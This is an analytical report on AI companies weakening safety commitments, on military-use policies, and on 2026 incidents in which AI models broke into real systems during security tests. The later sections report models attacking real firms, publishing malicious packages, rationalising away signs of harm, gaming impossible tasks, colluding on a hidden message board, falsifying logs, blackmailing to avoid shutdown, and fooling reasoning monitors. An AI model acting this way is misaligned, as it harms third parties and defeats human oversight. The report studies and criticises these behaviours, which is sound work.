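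On this evidence, "backslid" is a defensible description of Meta's language, but it does not fully describe the company's rules. The index also seems to treat the two companies differently. It advises Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments", but its recommendations for Meta do not mention pausing.

### Can broader coverage make up for a weaker duty to stop?

Meta's largest addition is a section on loss of control, which covers two failures, losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in use. The company first checks for warning signs, such as whether a model can do software tasks that take a professional two hours. It then tests whether the model can do a senior research engineer's work or evade monitoring. A model that could substantially contribute to either failure is subject to the same rules as one that could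 help with a weapon. This addition strengthens the duty to stop by extending it to a danger that the old framework left out.

Google DeepMind's additions make up less well for its weakened promise. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon and its security was unfinished, the new threshold for manipulation would not help, and the company's promise would be weaker than in 2024. The current framework does require an assessment if a model could evade monitoring while working inside Google, a problem for which the 2024 framework had no threshold. Whether the public is better protected overall depends on which of these dangers comes first.

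A softer duty might also make a company more honest about its thresholds, by easing the pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic. If reaching a threshold requires a milder response, a company has less to lose by setting its thresholds lower and admitting sooner that a model has reached them. Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels and Meta's broader standard fit this argument, although neither company has offered it as an explanation.

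Such a trade would be easier to trust if outsiders could see what the company did after a model crossed a threshold. Meta promises to publish its test results, safeguards and reasons for going ahead in a report with each frontier release. Google DeepMind's framework contains no equivalent promise to the public. The company "aims" to share relevant information with governments if a model past a threshold poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety.

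## Safety wording removed from missions and rules on military use

Google DeepMind's promise to pause is one of several commitments that AI companies have deleted. When a company redefines a term or adds a condition, outsiders can read and dispute the new wording. A deletion leaves no new wording, so readers need the old text to notice it. Deleting a word, however important it seems, changes little if another document contains the same duty, but it removes the duty if the company stated it nowhere else.

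### OpenAI's mission without "safely"

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit has to describe its mission every year in a US tax return. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, the mission was to build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the return for 2024, OpenAI cut the mission to one sentence, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means AI that matches people at most work.)

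Fortune (2026) wrongly reported that "safely" had appeared in every earlier filing. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the wording for every year since 2016 and found that OpenAI added the word only in 2022, although the aim of building safe AI is older.

| Tax year | Safety wording in the mission |
|---|---|
| 2016 to 2020 | OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology" |
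| 2021 | OpenAI will itself "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022 and 2023 | As in 2021, and the AI it builds "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | None |

OpenAI does not appear to have explained the change. In an article republished by The Fletcher School, the scholar of nonprofit accountability who first reported the change links it to OpenAI's transformation into an increasingly profit-focused business. The timing is consistent with that explanation, since Altman signed the return on November 17, 2025, about three weeks after the company restructured its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

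Another possible explanation is that OpenAI copied its legal purpose into the tax form. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which urged state officials to stop the restructuring, quotes the same short wording from OpenAI's Articles of Incorporation. The word also remains elsewhere in the return, where OpenAI describes AI that "safely benefits humanity" in a passage about its Safety and Security Committee. The mission line still matters, though, because, as Willison points out, the tax authorities can use it to judge whether a nonprofit is sticking to its mission.

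### The safety duty in OpenAI's corporate documents

OpenAI's corporate documents now contain a more specific safety duty than the tax form ever did. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the restructuring and demanded conditions before agreeing not to object. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists them. On safety and security issues, directors of the for-profit company must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

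The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds that the committee has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The nonprofit must give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's mission. The agreement does not require this notice for changes to the wording on the tax form.

Suppose a safety delay would cost OpenAI $1 billion in sales. A director is not allowed to consider the loss to stockholders when deciding whether to delay. But the director could perhaps argue that the money would have paid for research that serves the mission, and the mission has no wording on safety to counter that argument. The restriction's reach also depends on which decisions count as "safety and security" issues. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI has never publicly described how it interprets the phrase.

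There is some evidence that the arrangement works. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no pushback, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. Not For Private Gain acknowledges this but found no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time board members, has any dedicated staff. In September 2026 Kolter was still the only director of the nonprofit who was not also on the company's board, and OpenAI had until late October to name another.

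OpenAI's Charter, which the company agreed to use as its principles, still commits it to "doing the research required to make AGI safe". OpenAI also promises in the Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. This is the opposite of a clause that lets a company loosen its safeguards because of competitors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by this promise and to describe how it would keep it. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* compares the Charter with principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 and finds that the focus has moved towards economic and social questions.

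The missing "safely" is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's legal duties have shrunk. The other deleted phrase, about financial return, matches a real change in the restructuring, which removed the cap on investors' profits.

The British and American governments also dropped "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes. In February 2025 the British one became the AI Security Institute. Ministers said the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that censorship and regulation had advanced under the guise of national security and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Ministers were narrowing the institute's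 subject, whereas Lutnick was objecting to regulation. Both bodies continued to test for dangerous capabilities, and both examined GPT-5.3-Codex in 2026.

### Four companies open their models to the military

Deletions and exemptions affected the rules on military customers more directly, because they allowed work the companies had previously ruled out.

| Company and date | Earlier rule | Change |
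|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No use for weapons development or for "military and warfare" | Deleted the general military ban and kept a ban on developing or using weapons |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | The general usage policy, with no published exceptions for government agencies | Let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, but kept bans on weapons and domestic surveillance |
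| Meta, November 2024 | No military, warfare or espionage use of its Llama models | Left the text alone and exempted US national security agencies and their contractors |
| Google, February 2025 | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | Deleted the list of applications it would not pursue |

Only OpenAI and Google deleted text. Meta announced the exemption but left the military ban in its general rules, so comparing versions of those rules would not have revealed it.

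OpenAI first said that it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, such as not harming others. That is a poor reason for deleting a ban on military use, since few rules are easier to apply. For example, the old rule plainly excluded an army's payroll office, which the new one does not. OpenAI then gave the better reason that some national security work fits its mission. It was already helping the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, with tools to secure open-source software, and it was unclear whether the old ban allowed this.

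Google had made its pledge in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. When it dropped the pledge, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. Google now promises human oversight and due diligence in line with international law and human rights. The argument that democracies should lead supports working with their armed forces, but it does not explain why Google also dropped its pledge on surveillance.

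Meta similarly argued that the United States and its allies would benefit if American open models did better than China's. Anthropic said it had tailored its exceptions to let carefully selected agencies do beneficial work. All four companies made these changes publicly, so "safety-washing" is a poor description of the changes. People can still object to the new rules, and many Google employees had objected to military work before the pledge existed.

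### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

Anthropic had gone further than its rivals in working with the military before it fell out with the Pentagon. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier company to put models on the government's classified networks. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, also called AI existentially important for defending democracies and defeating their autocratic adversaries. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

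The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, according to Anthropic's later court petition, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September, the department insisted on access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The restrictions it defended in 2026 were therefore already much narrower than those it had set in 2024.

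The Pentagon said it could not let a private company dictate how it used its tools in a national security emergency, according to S&P Global. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, but argued that in a few cases AI can undermine democratic values rather than defend them, DW reported. He also argued that today's frontier systems are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

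On February 26, 2026, two days after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, Amodei refused the Pentagon's demand. The next day, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. In early March, the Pentagon formally labelled the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

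The Pentagon could have cancelled the contract instead of applying the label. Mowshowitz writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic was willing to accept termination and help with the transition. The label did more damage than cancellation would have because it also affected other companies that worked for the Pentagon.

### OpenAI's deal

Hours after the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*. OpenAI listed three "red lines", reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. It did not present the deal as abandoning Anthropic's limits. It also told the government that it should not label Anthropic a risk and asked it to offer every AI company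 the same terms, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*.

In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI relies heavily on technical controls. Its models run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field, where they might control a weapon. OpenAI also runs classifiers, programs that check how customers use a model, and says these let it verify that nobody crosses the red lines. But the contract lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", the kind of wording that Anthropic had refused. The Decoder calls this phrase the sticking point because it leaves plenty of room for interpretation.

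Suppose the department lawfully buys the phone location records of ten million Americans and wants a model to work out who attends which protests. A plain ban on mass surveillance rules this out even though the purchase was legal. A contract for all lawful purposes seems to allow it unless OpenAI's own red line applies, which depends on whether analysing purchased data counts as "surveillance". OpenAI's classifiers could detect the request but not resolve that question.

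The Decoder also asks why the Pentagon accepted red lines from OpenAI and not from Anthropic. Perhaps OpenAI's were weaker in practice, or the Pentagon wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public. Two courts later reached different conclusions about the second explanation.

### Two court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had issued its designations under two statutes. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked one designation in March (Axios, *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic*, 2026) and struck it down in August. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other in September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the statutes differ.

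| | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does the statute require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Was the Pentagon retaliating for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No, it was a contract dispute |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

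Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after labelling it a danger. She wrote that this was hardly consistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur", as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The D.C. Circuit majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority held that intentions did not matter, because training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulating the product.

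This reading creates a problem for any company that builds its safety rules into a model. The government had given up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), but the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates. By the same logic, the classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates might qualify. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that the government could now label any contractor a supply chain risk if the contractor enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes.

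On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

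### What the refusal cost and achieved

Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic puts its lost business in the billions of dollars. No court has confirmed that estimate, but the company did lose a customer that had signed a $200 million contract with it. It also gained some goodwill, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store in the days after the refusal. In November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock market debut. A company growing this fast could afford the lost business more easily than most.

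Amodei could not have known in February how the refusal would turn out, and the threats by then included the Defense Production Act, which the government might have used to force Anthropic to remove its limits. The refusal is therefore much better evidence of commitment than an untested promise. It also had a clear trigger, because the Pentagon demanded two specific uses, whereas a safety threshold leaves a company room to decide that a model has not quite reached it.

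The refusal did less to restrain the Pentagon. By September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic kept its own models out of the two disputed uses, but the terms set by OpenAI and other suppliers now determine whether the military can use AI for them. Not For Private Gain has asked whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee reviewed the Pentagon contract. The duty that survived OpenAI's restructuring covers the contract only if it counts as a "safety and security" issue.

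### Khlaaf and West on borrowed safety language

In April 2025, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued that AI companies were already weakening the standards for military technology. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they accuse the companies of "safety revisionism", by which they mean taking terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety-critical engineering and defining them more loosely. The products then appear to meet established standards, even though nobody has shown that they do.

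Their model of good practice is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found risk analysis. Starr separated the engineers' job of estimating how likely a system is to cause harm from society's job of deciding, through its elected representatives and regulators, how much harm to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, with a far lower target for design. A builder could then calculate a reactor's risk and compare it with a limit that someone else had set.

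Khlaaf and Myers West say that, with no agreed limit for AI, companies now set their own and justify a loose one by citing an arms race with China or speculative existential risks. Starr worked during the nuclear arms race and did not treat it as a reason to abandon limits. Khlaaf and Myers West add that the looser approach may defeat its own purpose, because unreliable and insecure systems would weaken the American military.

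OpenAI's contract fits this argument best. It refers to "well-established safety and oversight protocols", and OpenAI describes a "safety stack" that enforces the red lines. A safety engineer would want to know how often the classifiers miss a forbidden use and what miss rate is acceptable. OpenAI's published account of the deal gives neither figure, so outsiders can't check the assurance this language suggests.

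The changes at Google and Meta support only part of the argument. Both companies cited international competition, as Khlaaf and Myers West would predict. But they removed or waived a prohibition, which they could do without borrowing engineering terms. Neither company claimed that its models met an engineering standard for military use.

Anthropic's refusal is harder to fit into this account. Its claim that frontier models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons is an ordinary safety-engineering argument, and Anthropic used it to restrict military use even though this hurt the company. But Amodei argued for military AI as a way to defeat autocratic adversaries, and Anthropic supplied Claude for "mission-critical applications" such as intelligence analysis without publishing an acceptable error rate for them. Anthropic also decided by itself which uses were too dangerous, a decision Starr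 did not want technologists to make.

The Pentagon also raised a version of that last objection, but its alternative, "all lawful uses," is not a risk threshold either. A law can permit the military to use AI to choose targets without specifying how often the AI may be wrong. Khlaaf and Myers West want systems to meet a limit on such errors before the military relies on them, but neither side in the dispute publicly proposed one.

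## How companies used "misaligned" after the 2026 security incidents

AI companies use the word "aligned" about almost every model they release, but they have not agreed on what it means. Without agreement on what counts as an error, nobody can set a limit on errors. This became a practical problem in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic described its incidents four times in six weeks. At first it mostly blamed a badly configured test, but by September it was calling its models' behaviour misaligned.

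### Four senses of "aligned"

A model can do what its makers intend in one respect while failing in another. Suppose the invented company Northlight tells an AI agent to make the quarterly accounts balance by Friday. The agent finds a gap it can't explain and makes up an invoice to fill it. It notes this in its log and stops work when an accountant tells it to. Before release, the agent had answered honestly in 98% of Northlight's test conversations.

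| Sense of "aligned" | Does Northlight's agent qualify? |
|---|---|
| Follows instructions | Yes, the accounts balance |
| Shares the values its makers intended | No, Northlight wanted accurate accounts |
| Scores well on tests of behaviour | Yes, though none of the tests involved bookkeeping |
| Does not work against human oversight | Yes, it recorded what it did and stopped when told |

Northlight could cite three rows of the table to support calling this agent aligned. An auditor who found the invoice would, also correctly, call the agent misaligned.

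"Misaligned" can also describe a model's goals or its actions, and Anthropic used it both ways in 2025. In a study of what it called agentic misalignment, Anthropic applied the word to models that took harmful actions to pursue their goals after researchers had removed the ethical options. In a risk report, it cited a narrower commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy on "models pursuing misaligned goals". Northlight's agent took a misaligned action, but Northlight had given it the goal of balancing the accounts.

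This distinction is useful to researchers because a model with a hidden goal of its own might misbehave on any task and try to conceal it, whereas a model that pursues its assigned goals recklessly mostly causes trouble when a task is hard. But a company that says it found no misaligned goals has ruled out only the first problem, and many readers will think it has ruled out both.

### Good test results and bad behaviour

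Anthropic at first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected customers. In its risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals" that would raise the main risks it was studying. But it had seen the model willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks.

Fortune (2026) reported in May that Anthropic said it had fixed Claude's agentic misalignment. In the best-known test from the 2025 study, Claude controlled a fictional company's email and learned that the company planned to shut it down. In up to 96% of runs, it threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless the company cancelled the plan. A later Anthropic post claimed only "substantial progress" on the original blackmail tests and reported new failures in other simulations, including agents that altered records or hid a code change. Claude had improved on the blackmail tests,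 but this did not show that the wider problem was fixed. At least two of the real break-ins had already happened by then, and Anthropic had not noticed them.

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low. In September, Anthropic tested several models in simulations of the break-ins. In one simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%, even though they had the lowest rates of any production model on a test of biased reasoning.

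A low overall rate of misbehaviour can hide a very high rate in one kind of situation. Suppose Northlight tests a model in 1,000 ordinary situations and it misbehaves in 2, or 0.2%. If Northlight then adds 10 impossible tasks and the model misbehaves in 8, its rate on those tasks is 80%, but the overall rate rises only to about 1%. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution.

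According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, the model behaved better than its predecessor in simulations of the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI was less likely to notice if Astra misbehaved on purpose.

### What Anthropic's models did

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises built by the security firm Irregular. Each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them connected to the internet. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the anti-hacking filters that Anthropic uses on its public products.

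| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has assessed this case only briefly |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, in four separate runs | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
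| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | At first concluded that it was on a copy of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |

After OpenAI disclosed its own incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and found the first three cases it disclosed. It did not find the Opus 4.6 case, which dated from January, until August. A wider search of about 481 million records then found nothing else as serious.

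### Four accounts in six weeks

On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks.) Anthropic wrote that the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones, and that it had seen no model "pursuing a goal of its own". It conceded that Mythos 5 had gone further than was ideal.

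According to Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*, 22 members of Congress then wrote to Anthropic in August to demand details, and they wanted Congress to hold hearings. Anthropic replied on August 24 to Representative Greg Casar, who had led the effort. Nathan Calvin of Encode later quoted the reply in a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reprinted. Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals".

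A week later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security "as well as two alignment issues", and said the company's models were "not perfectly aligned". In a full assessment published on September 9, Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned and named the two issues as biased reasoning and recklessness. It defined biased reasoning as interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and recklessness as a willingness to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm.

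Anthropic said it made the change because it had relied too much on the models' own statements. Their written reasoning often called the internet a simulation, and in July Anthropic took this as a record of what they believed. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims on that basis, and says its wish to disclose the incidents quickly constrained it.

The later experiments are a good reason to doubt what Mythos 5 wrote. Researchers restarted the model from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual pieces of evidence to separate copies of the model without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that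 the systems were real. Measurements of the model's internal activity weakly supported the same doubt.

The unreleased research model also looked worse on closer study. In July, Anthropic had cited the fact that the model stopped its attack as a reason for cautious optimism. When researchers reran parts of the incident, the model continued the attack in most runs, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. The results for Opus 4.7 were more encouraging, because it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it had no authorisation.

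The models' explanations misled Anthropic's software as well as its staff. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. These would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

Anthropic still maintains that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet. That is compatible with calling the models misaligned, because the misconfigured tests let the models reach real companies, but misalignment explains why they attacked them.

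Evidence for this existed before the August letter. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in one of the institute's own tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a mistaken connection could not explain that case.

Anthropic also looked for causes in its training, and suspected environments where cheating was the only way, or the easier way, for a model to pass. During a month-long freeze in the spring, it had flagged problems of various kinds in more than 10% of its training environments. In a later experiment, it trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating, and the model attacked simulated outside systems to complete its tasks. The experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning in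 Mythos 5.

### OpenAI's and METR's accounts of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had disclosed its own incident on July 21. According to Anthropic's summary, OpenAI reported that its models had used a previously unknown flaw to leave an isolated test environment and then entered Hugging Face's systems. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR published separate findings. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims.

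METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks that were impossible to complete, and these agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. They wrongly believed that the scoring system would check whether they had used the intended method. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. It also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it fell outside their assigned tasks.

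The two organisations' vocabulary differs most on this point. OpenAI called one of the models involved its "highly-persistent internal model", a description that would be praise for an employee. METR described the agents' projects as cheating and placed the attack among "misalignment incidents". The same tendency to keep going can be called persistence or recklessness, depending on whether the speaker is describing how hard the model tried or what it was willing to do.

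The phrase "broken out of an isolated environment" covers only part of the containment failure. OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. According to The Next Web, Irregular described Anthropic's incidents and a similar one at Meta as a misconfiguration rather than an escape from a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. This fairly describes how the models reached the internet, but it does not explain why they attacked what they found there.

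METR said much less about fault at OpenAI. Its terms excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies and some related incidents, including a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI's report supplied some of the missing information. According to Casar's follow-up letter to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team had seen unauthorised communication between models in late May but that nobody had escalated its significance. After reading OpenAI's reply to Congress, Casar accused the company of "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices" (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026).

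METR disclosed limits on its independence. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although METR said it had noted every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. METR also wrote that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing. Even so, its account of the agents' conduct is unflattering to OpenAI.

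The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found falsified passages in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated, all on a small scale. Anthropic found no attempts at concealment and no coordination between agents in its four cases. Its July claim that the two companies' incidents were "quite different" therefore had some basis. OpenAI's agents worked against human oversight, while Anthropic's models pursued their assigned tasks recklessly but, as far as anyone has found, in the open. Both are kinds of misalignment, however, and in July Anthropic presented the difference as one between misalignment and operational error.

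### New evidence, a different definition or a different audience

Anthropic's change of language between July and September has three plausible explanations, which predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Anthropic changes its judgement after running experiments, and withdraws the claims they undermine | Well for the September assessment, less well for the August letter |
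| A different definition | When Anthropic denies misalignment it means goals, and when it admits misalignment it means actions | Well for all four accounts |
| A different audience | Lawmakers get milder language than technical readers do at about the same time | Well for August 24 and 31, but the public report in July was just as mild |

New evidence explains why Anthropic stopped vouching for what Mythos 5 believed, but it does not fully explain why the company had avoided the word "misaligned" before. In July, Anthropic already knew that Opus 4.7 had recognised a real company and continued to attack it, and that Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay" and then reasoned its way out of the concern. A willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a goal was enough to count as misaligned under the definition in Anthropic's 2025 study.

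The distinction between goals and actions better explains the wording. Even in September, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, so what its letter said about "misaligned goals" was consistent with its later findings. The letter was still misleading, because a member of Congress who read that the incidents were best understood as a misconfiguration would have concluded that the models had behaved acceptably given what they knew. Within a week, Anthropic publicly described two alignment failures.

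It is harder to tell whether Anthropic chose softer words for Congress. New results are unlikely to explain all of the difference between the August 24 letter and the August 31 post, because the letter already mentioned follow-up experiments. Casar complained that it gave very little information about their results. But whoever drafted the letter may have reused July's explanation. Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, reportedly called the wording a mistake that did not represent the company's best understanding. Anthropic walked the letter back, and Amodei later accepted that the company could have handled it better, according to Mowshowitz. If Anthropic had been trying to hide its view from lawmakers, it would also have been unwise to publish that view a week later, and Casar cited the post in his next letter.

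One pair of documents isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic chose milder terms for the letter deliberately or drafted it carelessly. If it adjusts its wording to the audience, its future letters to officials will probably keep using milder terms than the technical reports it publishes in the same weeks, but if the letter was a mistake, the terms will probably match.

Anthropic made its next disclosure on October 9. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Claude models had exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms they should not have and bypassed restrictions on some public data. Anthropic considered these cases less severe and said they had "minimal real-world impact". The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which oversees AI safety, called the conduct "unauthorised and fraudulent".

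In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall someone nearby who matched the description. The word in Ghaffary's account, "unintended", is accurate because Anthropic did not want its model to do this, but it would also apply to a software fault. A model that invents a witness statement has failed to share its makers' values, even if the police ignore the tip.

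## What the cases share and how far competition explains them

In the weeks after its security incidents, Anthropic criticized its own models more harshly in its public account. Most of the other changes since 2023 loosened a rule or made its requirements less clear.

| Case | Kind of change | Announced? | Reason given | Effect on the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that track capability | No rule changed; "safety" stretched to cover general ability | Nothing to announce | None | Unclear |
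| Anthropic's exception for rivals (2024) | Condition widened | Not in the changelog | None in the changelog | Weaker |
| Anthropic's security standard (2025) | Term redefined | Yes | Few employees could steal the weights | Weaker |
| Anthropic's pause pledge (2026) | General duty deleted | Yes | Pausing alone would not help, and the old rules created bad incentives | Weaker |
| Anthropic's automated research threshold (2026) | Threshold moved | Yes | To detect runaway acceleration | Mostly weaker |
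| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Thresholds moved, condition added, text deleted | Partly | To focus on the most severe risks | Mostly weaker, but stricter on cyberattacks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex | Wording reinterpreted | When asked, or on release day | "Experimental", "not a frontier model", limited autonomy | Unclear, because the text stayed the same |
| Google DeepMind's hold (2025) | Made optional, then deleted | Not in the framework | None | Weaker |
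| Meta's "Stop" (2026) | Label replaced, standard broadened | Yes | None for the label | Unclear |
| OpenAI's mission (2024 tax return) | Text deleted | No | None | Unclear, because other documents contain the duty |
| Rules on military use (2024–2025) | Text deleted or customers exempted | Yes | National security | Weaker |
| Anthropic's use of "misaligned" (2026) | Term reinterpreted | Yes | New experiments | No rule changed |

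Critics noticed many of these cases because a company had loosened something, so the table cannot show how often companies tighten their rules. For that, Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve framework revisions by seven developers. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Eight of the revisions came with some explanation from the company:

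| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | New | Changes the company clearly identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 35 of 79 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 28 of 86 |
| OpenAI, first to second version | 30 | 2 | 10 | 18 of 42 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 8 of 32 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 14 of 27 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 27 of 81 |
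| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 3 of 21 |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 7 of 24 |

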